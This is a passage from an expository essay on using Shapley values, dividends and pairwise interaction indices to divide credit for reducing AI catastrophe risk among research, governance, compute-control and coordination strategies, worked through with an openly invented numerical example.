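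Interactions are hard to estimate because they are differences between estimates. The interaction between T and G is v({T, G}) − v({T}) − v({G}). If each term has an independent error of 2 points, the interaction has an error of 2√3, or about 3.5 points.

Small interactions are hard to measure even in large medical trials. *Assessing Additive Interactions between Protective Factors Using Relative Risk Reduction* (Nova, Fazia and Bernardinelli, 2024) reanalysed data on statins and blood-pressure drugs from 27,020 people. Together, the two drugs seemed to prevent 4 more heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 1,000 people than the sum of their separate effects, but the data couldn't rule out an interaction of zero. In simulations, even 30,000 participants were too few to detect a small interaction reliably. A panel of a dozen experts won't do better, so a funder should treat small interactions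 as unknown.

### Using models and samples

A simulation can estimate the value of every coalition with little extra work. Mukerji and colleagues fitted their model to three years of data on about 100 million customers, then switched off parts of the shopping aids and calculated the lost revenue. If the whole set is worth 100, losing each of the three parts separately would cost 21.1, 53.9 and 29.3. These losses add up to 104.3, so the parts are slightly complementary overall.

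The results depended heavily on the model's original assumption that the aids affected purchases only in later weeks. Allowing effects within the same week raised the total from 75 to 100 and the first channel's value from 8.7 to 21.1. A model of AI catastrophe would rest on many such assumptions, with no sales records to fit them to.

Some simulators also divide the credit among interventions. *Using the Lives Saved Tool as part of evaluations* describes a health-planning model that credits preventive measures with their full effect first and treatment with only the remaining averted deaths. A funder who uses such a tool should take the totals for each combination and ignore the built-in division, because it depends on that fixed order.

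Twenty players form more than a million coalitions, which can be too many to evaluate even with a fast model. The funder can instead draw a random order of arrival, switch the players on one at a time, record what each adds, and average over many orders. A hundred orders of twenty players take at most 2,000 runs. Using more orders reduces the sampling error but not errors in the model itself. The sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders, so if a player's contribution typically varies by 4 points from one order to the next, a hundred orders reduce that error to 0.4 points.

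A panel of people can't answer 2,000 questions, but it can estimate only the single strategies and the pairs, and assume that larger groups bring no further interactions. This takes 10 estimates for four strategies and 55 for ten. The panel can then test the assumption by estimating a few trios directly. The World Health Organization programme simplifies further by multiplying the effects of treatments that act on the same rate, so it needs estimates only for single treatments. For AI safety, that method would rule out in advance the interactions the funder wants to find.

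### Recording disagreement

Suppose one expert thinks T is worth 10, G 4 and the pair 14, while another says 2, 1 and 3. Neither sees any interaction, but if the funder combines the first expert's single values with the second's value for the pair, the interaction appears to be 3 − 14 = −11. The reverse combination gives +11. Murray and colleagues run a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws thousands of random values to show the range of possible results, and they avoid this error by taking all the values in each draw from a single expert. A funder should likewise calculate the interactions within each expert's table before comparing them across experts.

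*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median probability of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent. Someone who puts the risk at 5 percent can't credit any set of strategies with removing more than 5 points, so the most worried experts will dominate the result if a funder averages experts' tables in percentage points. Writing each expert's starting risk next to their table makes this effect visible.

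Individual answers, unlike a single average, also let the funder check later which experts were right and trust them more next time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts gave an 81 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040, and another quarter gave only 30 percent.

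Experts who disagree about the numbers may still agree on what matters for a decision. Jackson and colleagues note that two models can give very different figures for total damage and still rank the possible measures in the same order. They also suggest checking whether a Shapley ranking stays stable when different experts supply the inputs. For each pair of strategies, the funder could report how many experts consider them complements, how many consider them substitutes, and the range of estimates for the size of the effect. The funder should also report the uncertainty in the shares. *Metabolic syndrome and liver fibrosis in nondiabetic MASLD*, a study of 1,306 people, estimated values for all 32 coalitions of five health problems and gave a confidence interval for each problem's Shapley value; none of the five Shapley values differed significantly from zero.

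### The running example

All the numbers in this example are invented. With every strategy absent, the risk of catastrophe is 40 percent. The coalitions remove these percentage points:

| Strategies present | Points of risk removed |
|---|---|
| One | T 6, G 2, C 3, K 1 |
| Two | TG 12, TC 11, TK 6, GC 3, GK 3, CK 10 |
| Three | TGC 15, TGK 12, TCK 17, GCK 10 |
| All four | TGCK 21 |

The interactions are easier to see after splitting each worth into dividends. A coalition's dividend is the part of its worth that none of its smaller coalitions accounts for:

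d(S) = v(S) − the sum of d(R) over every smaller coalition R inside S.

A single strategy's dividend is its own worth. A pair's dividend is its worth minus the worth of each strategy alone, so T and G have a dividend of 12 − 6 − 2 = +4.

| Pair | Dividend | Reason for the sign |
|---|---|---|
| T and G | +4 | A law gets developers to adopt safety methods and limits how much of the gain they can spend on more power |
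| T and C | +2 | Slower development gives researchers time, which outweighs the compute they lose |
| T and K | −1 | An agreement to slow down leaves less risk for research to remove |
| G and C | −2 | Both restrain the same large training runs |
| G and K | 0 | Overlap within countries cancels out support between them |
| C and K | +6 | Counting chips lets the parties check that everyone is keeping an agreement |

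Coalitions of three or four strategies add nothing beyond their members' single worths and pair dividends. For T, C and K, the single worths sum to 10 and the pair dividends to 2 − 1 + 6 = 7, which accounts for all 17 points. For all four strategies, the single worths sum to 12 and the pair dividends to 9, for a total of 21. Real strategies may well have three-way interactions, but the example leaves them out so that a reader can check every number by hand.

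These values also depend on the baseline. If the funder treats an existing law as part of the baseline, technical research alone is worth 12 − 2 = 10 points instead of 6, and compute controls alone are worth 1 point instead of 3.

### Choosing a scale

Whether two strategies interact depends on how the funder measures their effects. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) shows this with data on lung cancer. The risk was 0.11 percent for people with neither exposure, 0.67 percent with asbestos alone, 0.95 percent with smoking alone and 4.5 percent with both. Together, the exposures added about 3 percentage points more than the sum of their separate effects, so the interaction is positive when measured in differences. But smoking alone multiplied the risk by 8.6 and asbestos alone by 6.1. If these effects multiplied, the two exposures together would raise the risk by a factor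 of about 53. The actual factor was 41, so the interaction is negative when measured in ratios. If two causes both have an effect, they must interact on at least one of these scales.

Safety strategies can behave in the same way. The two earlier measures that each halve a 40 percent risk are substitutes when value is measured in percentage points, with a dividend of 30 − 20 − 20 = −10. They are independent when value is measured in log risk, because each is worth ln(40/20) = 0.693 and together they are worth ln(40/10) = 1.386, which is the sum.

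Steps that must both succeed produce the opposite pattern. Suppose a treaty works only if countries sign it and inspectors can verify it. The chance of signing is 20 percent and the chance of verification is 30 percent, so the treaty has a 0.2 × 0.3 = 6 percent chance of working. One grant raises the chance of signing to 60 percent, and another raises the chance of verification to 60 percent.

| | Starting chance | First alone | Second alone | Both | Dividend in points | Dividend in logs |
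|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two measures that each halve a risk | 40% | 20% | 20% | 10% | −10 | 0 |
| Two steps that must both succeed | 6% | 18% | 12% | 36% | +12 | 0 |

The treaty grants are complements in probability, since they add 12 and 6 percentage points separately but 30 together. They are independent in log probability, because one triples the chance of success and the other doubles it, whichever is funded first.

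A funder should measure the value function in percentage points of risk. For a fixed event, expected deaths are proportional to its probability, so a percentage point of risk is worth the same whichever strategy removes it. This isn't true of proportional reductions. VanderWeele and Knol imagine having 100 doses of a drug that raises the cure rate from 2 to 5 percent in one group of patients and from 4 to 9 percent in another. The cure rate rises by a larger ratio in the first group, but giving the doses to the second cures five extra people instead of three.

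Another advantage of points, as Nova and colleagues show, is that an interaction has the same size whether one counts risk removed or safety gained. Logs lack this property. For example, the two measures that each halve the risk are independent in log risk but substitutes in the log of the chance of avoiding catastrophe.

Logs are still useful for working out how strategies combine. *Annual Research Review*, a paper on developmental disorders, makes a similar distinction, recommending absolute differences for public health and multiplication for causes that act in successive stages. An expert may find it natural to say that a measure would halve the remaining risk, and can be right about that even when unsure whether the risk is 40 percent or 10 percent. The funder can record such answers as proportions and convert them to percentage points before calculating anything else. The conversion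 depends on the starting risk, so the two halving measures have a dividend of −10 points at 40 percent but −2.5 points at 10 percent.

It's also worth checking whether an interaction keeps its sign when risk is measured on a different scale. In the running example, C alone leaves a risk of 37 percent and K alone leaves 39. If they were independent in log risk, together they would leave 37 × 39 / 40, or about 36 percent, which is a reduction of about 4 points. They actually remove 10, so they are complements on both scales. The other four pairs with non-zero interactions also keep their signs, and G and K remain very close to independent. But in log risk, T, C and K also have a small positive three-way interaction, so the example lacks higher dividends partly because risk is measured in points.

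## Computing the Shapley value and testing its axioms

In the running example, all four strategies together reduce the risk of catastrophe from 40 to 19 percent. To divide those 21 percentage points with the Shapley value, we add the strategies one at a time and credit each with the reduction in risk it produces when added.

### From orders of arrival to shares

In the order T, C, K, G, technical research comes first and gets credit for the 6 points it removes alone. Compute controls raise the total from 6 to 11, so they get 5. Coordination raises it to 17 and gets 6, and governance raises it to 21 and gets 4. The credits sum to 21, as they would in any order, because each strategy's credit is the amount it adds to the previous total.

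The order matters a lot to the individual strategies. If coordination had arrived straight after research, it would have got nothing, since T and K together are worth 6, the same as T alone. A funder could use the order in which the strategies really began, but then a law that passed a year earlier would earn different credit for the same result. The Shapley value averages over every order instead. For n members, the share of member i is

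φ_i = (1/n!) · Σ [v(everyone up to and including i) − v(everyone before i)],

where the sum runs over all n! orders. Four strategies have 24.

Many of these orders repeat the same calculation. When C and K are present and G isn't, research adds 7 points whether C or K came first. Grouping the orders by who has already arrived gives a second form, which Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the "Why"*, set out beside the first:

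φ_i = Σ [|S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

Here the sum runs over the coalitions S that don't contain i, and |S| is the number of members in S. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. There are |S|! ways to arrange the members of S and (n − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those who come after i. For technical research, the calculation looks like this:

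| Already present | Points T adds | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 1/4 |
| G; C; K | 10; 8; 5 | 1/12 each |
| GC; GK; CK | 12; 9; 7 | 1/12 each |
| GCK | 11 | 1/4 |

The weighted sum is 8.5. It equals the average of the four row averages, which are 6, 7.67, 9.33 and 11.

Dividends make this much quicker. In any order, a coalition's dividend appears at the moment its last member arrives. Each member is last equally often, so on average each gets an equal part of the dividend:

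φ_i = Σ d(S) / |S|, over every coalition S that contains i.

The economists Kalai and Samet (1987), in *On Weighted Shapley Values*, describe the same calculation as a series of payouts, an idea they trace to John Harsanyi. Single members first collect what they are worth alone, and each larger coalition then pays out its dividend. In the running example, each strategy keeps its own worth and gets half the dividend of each pair it belongs to:

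T = 6 + 4/2 + 2/2 − 1/2 = 8.5

G = 2 + 4/2 − 2/2 + 0/2 = 3

C = 3 + 2/2 − 2/2 + 6/2 = 6

K = 1 − 1/2 + 0/2 + 6/2 = 3.5

### Arriving first and arriving last

A strategy gets only its standalone value if it is added first, and its counterfactual impact if it is added last, because all the other strategies are already in place.

| Strategy | Arriving first | Shapley value | Counterfactual impact |
|---|---|---|---|
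| Technical research (T) | 6 | 8.5 | 11 |
| Governance (G) | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Compute controls (C) | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Coordination (K) | 1 | 3.5 | 6 |
| Sum | 12 | 21 | 30 |

The pair dividends sum to 9. The first column omits them, so its total is 9 too low, and the last column counts each of them twice, which makes its total 9 too high.

Every Shapley value in the table is exactly halfway between the numbers on either side of it. A strategy that arrives last completes every coalition it belongs to, so it gets its own worth plus the full dividend of each pair it is in. The Shapley value gives it its own worth plus half of each of those dividends, which is the midpoint between its own worth and what it gets by arriving last.

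With a three-way interaction, the midpoint would generally no longer equal the Shapley value. Suppose that T, C and K together removed 3 further points that no pair of them accounts for, so that the total is 24. Each one's Shapley value would rise by 1 point, but its counterfactual impact would rise by 3 and its midpoint by 1.5. The midpoints would then sum to 25.5, which is more than the total. A funder who has only the first and last columns can use the midpoint as a quick estimate of the Shapley value, but should first check whether the midpoints sum to the total. They can do so even when they differ from the Shapley values, because positive and negative interactions in groups of three or more can cancel in the sum.

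### Sampling the orders

Shubik (1984), in *The Cooperative Form, the Value and the Allocation of Joint Costs*, calls the calculation laborious for more than five or six members, unless the problem has some special structure to exploit. Computers have moved that limit, but ten players still have 3.6 million orders and twenty have over two quintillion. Sampling random orders, as with a large simulation, leaves a standard error of

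σ / √m,

where m is the number of sampled orders and σ is the standard deviation of a player's marginal contribution from one order to the next.

The running example is small enough to find σ exactly. Compute controls add from 1 to 11 points, depending on which strategies are already present, and σ is 3.2. An estimate would need about 4,000 sampled orders to fall within 0.1 of their true share 95 percent of the time. Only 24 orders exist here, so it is easier to go through them all. But the formula doesn't depend on the number of players, so about 4,000 samples would also be enough for twenty players if their contributions varied by similar amounts.

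Running each order backwards as well can save most of this work. The reverse of T, C, K, G is G, K, C, T, in which governance gets 2, coordination 1, compute controls 7 and research 11. Averaging the two orders gives

T (6 + 11)/2 = 8.5, G (4 + 2)/2 = 3, C (5 + 7)/2 = 6, K (6 + 1)/2 = 3.5,

which are the exact Shapley values. In an order and its reverse, each member of a pair arrives after the other once, so the two share their dividend equally. If only pairs interact, one order and its reverse are enough, and a panel of experts has to estimate 7 coalitions instead of 15. The funder can then try another order and its reverse. If the answer changes, either larger groups interact or the estimates contain errors.

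When the estimates come from people, using fewer coalitions makes the shares less accurate. Suppose each estimate has an independent error of 2 points. With all 15 coalitions, many of the errors cancel and each share has an error of about 1 point. With only 7, the error is between 1.7 and 2 points. Close rankings remain uncertain even with all 15. In the example, coordination is half a point ahead of governance, but the error in that difference would be about 1.5 points.

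### Why these axioms allow only one division

Averaging over orders is one of many ways to divide 21 points. Shapley's argument for it in 1953 started from axioms, meaning conditions that he thought any reasonable division should satisfy. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* gives his original list of three, in which a single condition does the work of two in the modern list. The usual four are:

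- *Efficiency*: the shares sum to the worth of the coalition of everyone.
- *Symmetry*: two members who add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them get equal shares.
- *Null player*: a member who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- *Additivity*: if one value function is the sum of two others, each member's share under it is the sum of that member's shares under the two.

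Only the Shapley value satisfies all four axioms. The proof breaks a value function into *unanimity games*. In the unanimity game of a coalition S, the worth is 1 if every member of S is present and 0 otherwise. The example of an alignment method and a rule that are worth 100 together and nothing apart is a unanimity game multiplied by 100. Any value function is a sum of unanimity games, each multiplied by its coalition's dividend. The running example has nine nonzero terms, one for each strategy and one for every pair except G and K.

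Airiau's *Cooperative Games Lecture 7* then applies the axioms to one piece at a time. Take the piece for G and C, which is worth −2 whenever both are present. Research and coordination add nothing to it, so by the null-player axiom they get 0. Governance and compute controls are interchangeable in it, so by symmetry their shares are equal. By efficiency the shares sum to −2, so each gets −1. The axioms determine the shares of every other piece in the same way, and additivity requires the funder to add up each strategy's shares across the pieces. Each dividend must therefore be shared equally among the strategies in its piece. This rule does satisfy the axioms. For instance, it satisfies efficiency because the credits in every order sum to the total, so their averages do too.

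Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, shows that the axioms determine the Shapley value even if we apply them only to the funder's own problem, the smaller problems left when some players are missing, and sums and differences of these. A funder can therefore use the value to divide credit for AI safety without accepting the axioms for unanimity games unrelated to that problem.

### Young's route

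Peyton Young published a theorem in 1985 that characterizes the Shapley value without additivity or the null-player axiom. An earlier version, *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* (Young, 1982), replaces both axioms with one condition, *strong monotonicity*. It requires that if a member adds at least as much to every coalition under one value function as under another for the same members, its share under the first must be at least as large. Young proves that only the Shapley value is efficient, symmetric and strongly monotonic.

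This condition is easier to defend to a grantee than additivity. Under it, a team that becomes more useful in every combination can't lose credit. A team's credit also depends only on its own marginal contributions, because its share must be the same under any two value functions that give it the same contributions.

Some natural rules fail the test. A funder might correct the double counting in counterfactual impacts by scaling them all down in proportion until they sum to 21. In the running example, research would then get 11/30 of 21, or 7.7 points. Now suppose the dividend from combining compute controls and coordination is 12 instead of 6. Research adds the same amount to every coalition as before, but the total is now 27 and the impacts sum to 42, so research gets 11/42 of 27, or 7.1 points. It loses credit under this rule because two other strategies work better together, whereas its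 Shapley value stays at 8.5.

Young's working paper covers only games in which merging separate coalitions never loses value. The running example isn't such a game, because G and C are worth 2 and 3 apart but only 3 together. A short argument with dividends works for any value function. If every dividend is zero, all members are interchangeable and there is nothing to divide, so each gets 0. Next, suppose the theorem holds for value functions with up to k non-zero dividends, and take one with k + 1. If a member is missing from at least one of the k + 1 coalitions with non-zero dividends, setting that coalition's dividend to zero doesn't change what the member adds to any coalition. Its share therefore doesn't change either, and it equals the member's Shapley value because only k non-zero dividends remain. The other members belong to all k + 1 coalitions, so they are interchangeable and split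 the remainder equally, as they do under the Shapley value.

### Handing out the joint surplus

Shubik suggested in 1962 that a company could treat Shapley's axioms as accounting conventions. This seems like the right attitude for a funder, who can drop any axiom that doesn't suit the purpose of the accounts.

The efficiency axiom requires the strategies' shares to add up to the full 21 points, which suits a board that wants to know where those points came from. But the four strategies would remove a total of only 12 points if each were used alone, and the other 9 come from combining them. The Shapley value splits the 6 points that C and K produce jointly equally between them, although no experiment could show that 3 of those points belong to compute controls alone. A more cautious report would list 12 points as separate contributions and 9 as joint, without dividing the 9 among the strategies.

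According to Shubik, economists have often asked why anyone bothers to assign joint costs, while accountants want every cost allocated. He thinks the economists' objection has force only if they can offer a better method for the purpose at hand. I think whether a funder needs an allocation depends on the decision. Deciding whether to keep the whole package of four programmes requires only its total worth and its cost, but dividing credit among the programme heads requires an allocation.

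Efficiency also divides all the credit among the listed players. AI developers are part of the background in the running example, so they get nothing for adopting safety methods or obeying the law. Suppose the funder adds them as a fifth player and assumes that no strategy achieves anything without their cooperation. Each strategy's worth on its own then becomes the dividend of a pair that includes the developers, and each pair's dividend becomes that of a trio that includes them. The developers get 12/2 + 9/3 = 9 points, and the four strategies get 12 between them. Neither division is wrong, but "the strategies removed 21 points" describes what the strategies achieve when developers cooperate.

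The null-player axiom is harder to object to, as long as the funder remembers that a strategy's contribution is measured only by the chosen outcome. A training programme whose graduates start to matter in twelve years gets no credit if the value function counts only the first ten. A strategy that adds nothing to some combinations can still get credit for what it adds to others. Coordination adds nothing to research, or to research and governance together, but it gets 3.5 points because it adds 6 or 7 whenever compute controls are present.

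### Cost, effort and spare researchers

Symmetry depends only on the value function. Suppose two hundred researchers spent ten years on the alignment method, and a small legal team drafted the rule in a month. Each is useless without the other, so each still gets 50 of the 100. Kalai and Samet give two reasons to doubt symmetry: players may put in unequal effort, and one player may represent many people while another represents few.

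Being replaceable lowers a team's Shapley value only if the funder's list of players includes the replacement. Suppose research teams A and B can each supply the method, so the world is worth 100 when the rule and at least one team are present. The rule adds the full 100 in every order except the two in which it comes first, so its share is 66.7 and each team's is 16.7. If the funder leaves team B off the list, team A gets 50 for the same work.

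The shares can also depend on whether players are counted separately or together. In an example from *Understanding Shapley Values with Venn Diagrams*, Alice, Bob and Charlie split a $17 software bill and pay $5.50, $6.50 and $5. If Alice and Bob enter as a single buyer, they pay $9.50 between them instead of $12, and Charlie pays $7.50 instead of $5. The running example doesn't have this problem because its players interact only in pairs. Merging research and governance into one player would give it 11.5 points, the same total they get separately. But with the invented three-way dividend of 3 points for T, C and K, merging T and C would raise K's part of that dividend from 1 point to 1.5.

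### Weighted Shapley values

*A New Weight Scheme for the Shapley Value* (Haeringer, 1998) quotes a remark from Shapley's doctoral thesis that symmetry may not suit players who differ in, for example, bargaining ability. A *weighted Shapley value* gives each player a positive weight and divides each coalition's dividend among its members in proportion to their weights. If research has a weight of 2 and the other strategies have 1, research receives two thirds of each dividend it shares with one other strategy. The values are then T 9.3, G 2.3, C 5.7 and K 3.7, which still sum to 21.

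Coordination gains slightly from the extra weight on research because T and K overlap, with a dividend of −1, and research now bears two thirds of that loss. Raising a player's own weight can even lower its share. Haeringer gives a three-player game in which equal weights produce shares of 5, 5 and 2. Tripling the third player's weight lowers its share to 1.8 because it then bears more of a large negative dividend.

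Haeringer's solution is to invert the weights whenever a dividend is negative, so that a player with a larger weight takes more of the gains and less of the losses. But in the same game with weights of 1, 2 and 3, this oddly gives the first player a share of about −1.05, although that player never lowers the worth of any coalition it joins. It would be hard to explain to a grantee why it gets negative credit for work that only helped.

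The ordinary Shapley value is the same whether the funder starts with no strategies and adds them or starts with all of them and removes them. With weights, the two calculations can give different results. Suppose the alignment method has a weight of 2 and the rule a weight of 1. Dividing the gains from adding them gives the method 66.7 of the 100. Dividing the losses from removing them gives it only 33.3. Removing either one loses the full 100, so the two losses count the same 100 twice, and two-thirds of the excess is deducted from the method's share. Kalai and Samet treat these as two separate families of weighted values, one suited to sharing revenue and the other to sharing costs. The two families have essentially only the unweighted value in common.

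The biggest difficulty is choosing the weights. Kalai and Samet replace symmetry with weaker axioms and show that anyone who accepts them has to use some weighted value, but the axioms don't determine the weights. Where players are groups of people, they suggest using the size of each group. That would undo the effect of merging T and C, since the merged player, with a weight of 2, would get 2 of the 3 points and K would again get 1.

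Shubik describes a case with another obvious measure, the number of days spent at each place. Shapley once attended a conference on joint costs and visited Yale University on the same trip. He divided his travel expenses between the two hosts with a weighted value he had designed to use the number of days, and both hosts paid.

Safety strategies have no equivalent of days. Weighting them by spending would give more credit to whichever team cost more for the same result, and weighting them by effort would do much the same. Weights for bargaining power make sense if the players are negotiating over money, which isn't the case for technical research and governance. A funder is usually better off keeping the weights equal and listing each strategy's cost next to its share. Spare teams belong in the list of players, so that the value function can include how much they matter.

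### Averaging over scenarios

Additivity has a practical use when the funder is unsure of the value function. Suppose there's an even chance that counting chips won't help anyone verify an agreement, so that the dividend of C and K is 0 instead of 6. If the link fails, compute controls get 3 points and coordination gets 0.5. If it works, they get 6 and 3.5. Additivity lets the funder average the two cases:

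| | Link works | Link fails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| G | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| K | 3.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Total | 21 | 15 | 18 |

The averages are also the Shapley values of the average table, where the link has a dividend of 3. Airiau notes that additivity is attractive when the worths are expected values, as they are here.

With a panel of experts, dividing each expert's table and averaging the shares likewise gives the same answer as averaging the tables first. This no longer holds if the funder turns each expert's shares into percentages before averaging, because the experts' totals differ.

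Averaging across scenarios also fails on a log scale, although using log risk barely changes the division in the running example. Research's share of the total falls from 40.5 to 39.0 percent, and coordination's rises from 16.7 to 17.7 percent. Suppose instead that the strategies are equally likely to do nothing, leaving the risk at 40 percent, or to cut it to 0.4 percent. The expected risk is then 20.2 percent, about half of what it was. In logs, the two reductions are 0 and ln(100) = 4.6, and their average of 2.3 corresponds to a risk of 4 percent. A funder who averaged shares in log risk would therefore divide credit for a tenfold reduction when the strategies had only halved the expected risk.

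## How interactions mislead a reader of Shapley values

Two strategies can each have a Shapley value of 5 in situations that call for quite different decisions. Here are three invented cases in which A and B are the only strategies:

| | A alone | B alone | Both | Shapley values | Sensible funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 and 5 | Either one, or both |
| Complements | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 and 5 | Both or neither |
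| Substitutes | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 and 5 | Exactly one |

With two strategies, a strategy's Shapley value is the average of what it adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes second. Independent strategies each add 5 in either position. Complements each add 0 when first and 10 when second, while substitutes each add 10 when first and 0 when second. The average is 5 in all three cases.

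Suppose each strategy costs 4, in the same units as its worth. A funder who compares each strategy's Shapley value of 5 with its cost of 4 will pay for both strategies in all three cases. That works for independent strategies. It also works for complements, unless the money runs out after the first one, in which case the funder has spent 4 and achieved nothing. With substitutes it wastes 4, since either one alone would have achieved the full 10. If each strategy costs 6 instead, the funder will pay for neither, and with substitutes will miss the chance to buy 10 for 6.

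The running example has the same problem. Suppose all four programmes cost the same and the funder can afford two. The two with the largest shares, research (8.5) and compute controls (6), together remove 11 points of risk. Research and governance remove 12, although governance has the smallest share (3). If the funder can afford three programmes, the best choice leaves out governance, so no ranking of individual programmes gives the best choice for both budgets.

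In *Shapley values* (2019), the forecaster Nuño Sempere argues that donors who each maximise their own Shapley value per dollar will together do the most good per dollar. His examples support this for complements. Suppose twenty people can join one project worth 100 that needs all of them, or each run their own project worth 10. If they maximise their counterfactual impact, they all join the shared project and produce 100, whereas if they maximise their Shapley value, they work separately and produce 200.

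But the claim fails for substitutes. Suppose two donors have 4 each. If each pays for one of the substitutes, they achieve 10 and each gets credit for 5. If one of them pays for an unrelated project worth 4.5 instead, the total rises to 14.5, but that donor's credit falls from 5 to 4.5. A donor who cares only about its own Shapley value will therefore fund the duplicate. Sempere's proof, which he calls informal, doesn't cover this case.

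An easy precaution is to print each strategy's counterfactual impact next to its Shapley value. The impact is 5 for the independent strategies, 10 for the complements and 0 for the substitutes, so a reader can tell the three cases apart. With more than two strategies, the comparison shows only the net effect of all the interactions. Coordination, for example, has a Shapley value of 3.5 and an impact of 6, so on balance it complements the rest. But a reader can't tell from these two numbers that it overlaps slightly with research and depends heavily on compute controls.

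### A number for each pair

To find out which partner matters, a funder needs a number for each pair. According to Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal, in *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*, the game theorist Guillermo Owen probably made the first attempt at one, and Murofushi and Soneda rediscovered his formula twenty years later. Roubens and Grabisch (1999), in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, derived interaction indices for groups of any size from axioms. For members i and j, the index is

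I(i, j) = Σ [|S|! · (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)!] · [v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)],

where the sum runs over the coalitions S that contain neither i nor j. The second bracket is the change in j's marginal contribution when i is already present. It is positive if i makes j more useful and negative if i makes j less useful. To understand the weight, imagine that i and j always arrive together, as if they were one player. The weight is then the chance that exactly the members of S arrive before them in a random order.

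With two strategies, S can only be the empty coalition, which has weight 1. The index is therefore 10 − 5 − 5 = 0 for the independent strategies, 10 − 0 − 0 = +10 for the complements and 10 − 10 − 10 = −10 for the substitutes.

In the running example, the bracket for compute controls and coordination is 17 − 11 − 6 + 6 = 6 when research is already present. It is also 6 for every other coalition the pair could join, because there are no interactions among three or more strategies, so the index equals the pair's dividend. The same is true of the other pairs, so C and K are still the strongest complements, at +6, and G and C are still the strongest substitutes, at −2.

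*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) describes a property that makes the index easier to explain to a board. The index for a pair equals one member's Shapley value when the other is always present, minus its Shapley value when the other is always absent. Compute controls have a Shapley value of 9 points when coordination is always present and 3 points when it is always absent, so the index for the pair is 6 points.

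Averaging over coalitions can hide a change of sign. In the earlier example, any two of the three strategies achieve the full result, worth 100. For any pair, the bracket is +100 when the third strategy is absent and −100 when it is present. Each has a weight of one half, so the index is 0 for every pair, as it would be for independent strategies. The funder should fund any two, but would not see this from the Shapley values (33.3 each) or the pair indices. A funder with few enough strategies should look at the individual brackets before averaging them.

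### Indices that add up to the total

The interaction index isn't an additional share of the total. For the complements, the two Shapley values already sum to the total of 10, and adding the index would give 20. Two later indices do divide the total among single strategies and pairs together.

The Shapley-Taylor index of Dhamdhere and colleagues gives each strategy only what it is worth alone. It then puts the strategies in random order and credits each pair with its interaction just before either member arrives. When the calculation stops at pairs, the pairs also absorb any effects of larger groups. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) treats the task as curve fitting. It chooses the values of singles and pairs that most closely reproduce the worth of every coalition while matching the full total exactly.

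In the running example, both indices equal the dividends, which sum to 21, but they can differ completely when larger groups interact. For example, when any two of three strategies are enough to achieve the full value, Shapley-Taylor gives 0 to each strategy and 33.3 to each pair, while Faith-Shap gives 33.3 to each strategy and 0 to each pair.

Tsai and colleagues give an example in which the indices differ even in sign. Eleven people can work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each person adds 1, but every pair on the team loses 0.1 through friction. For each pair, the Shapley-Taylor index is +0.1, the interaction index is 0 and Faith-Shap is −0.091. Tsai and colleagues prefer the negative value because people get in each other's way in almost every team. But the positive value is also partly right, because two people starting from nothing need each other. A funder's choice of index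 depends on whether the field is empty or crowded. AI safety has hundreds of active researchers but very little dedicated funding for compute controls, so the same index may suit one strategy better than another.

### The cost of larger groups

A funder could go on to estimate the interactions of trios and quartets. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) wants these interactions because nobody can work out synergies or redundancies from individual Shapley values. It also notes that a full set of interactions, up to the size of the whole group, reproduces the value function exactly. But the number of terms and the error in each both grow. The last column below assumes four strategies and an independent error of 2 points in each of the 15 estimated worths.

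| Size of group | Terms with 4 strategies | With 10 | With 20 | Error in each index, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4 | 10 | 20 | 1.0 |
| Two | 6 | 45 | 190 | 2.0 |
| Three | 4 | 120 | 1,140 | 3.9 |
| Four | 1 | 210 | 4,845 | 7.7 |

The error roughly doubles with each step. A panel that can estimate a strategy's share to within a point may therefore have little idea whether three strategies interact. Among the pairs in the running example, only C and K, and perhaps T and G, would have interactions large enough to distinguish clearly from the error.

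If a simulation supplies the worths, the funder can estimate interactions by sampling random orders, as for the shares. *SHAP-IQ* (2023) offers one approximation method for interactions of any size. In their experiments, Dhamdhere and colleagues calculated interactions only among the inputs with the largest individual values. This shortcut is risky for a funder. In the example, keeping only the two strategies with the largest shares, research and compute controls, would leave out coordination, which is part of the strongest interaction.

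### Counting one strategy as two

Interactions are also why shares can change when a funder splits or merges players. Suppose coordination consists of a team of negotiators and a team of inspectors, and neither achieves anything without the other. If the funder now lists them as two players, the programmes stay the same, and all four strategies together still remove 21 points.

The 6 points that compute controls and coordination produce together are now split among three players, so compute controls get a third of them instead of half, and their Shapley value falls from 6 to 5. The two coordination teams get 2.17 each, or 4.33 together, up from 3.5 when coordination was a single player. Research gains slightly, because a third of its overlap with coordination is now deducted from its value instead of half.

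The change goes the other way if the teams can replace each other. Suppose either one could secure the agreement without help:

| How the funder lists coordination | T | G | C | K in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One player | 8.5 | 3 | 6 | 3.5 |
| Two teams, both necessary | 8.67 | 3 | 5 | 4.33 |
| Two teams, either one enough | 8.33 | 3 | 7 | 2.67 |

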